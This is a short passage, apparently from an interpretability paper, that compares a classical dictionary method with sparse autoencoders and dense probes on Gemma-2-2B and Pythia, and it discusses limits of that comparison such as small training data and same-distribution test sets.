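| Gemma-2-2B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 95.6% |

The classical method beat the SAE on all eight datasets for Gemma, so a better dictionary or better codes may recover some of what SAEs lose. The classical method's lead over the dense probe was only about 0.2 points for each model. The Pythia comparison is weak evidence about well-trained SAEs because it used just 50,000 tokens of training text, while Korznikov and colleagues trained theirs on 500 million. The classifiers could also use the whole code, so this didn't test probes with few features.

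Most importantly, the test texts came from the same distribution as the training texts. To test the argument about unseen combinations, researchers would need natural text in which they know which concepts are present and can keep particular pairs of concepts out of the training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that allows this and leave building one to future work.
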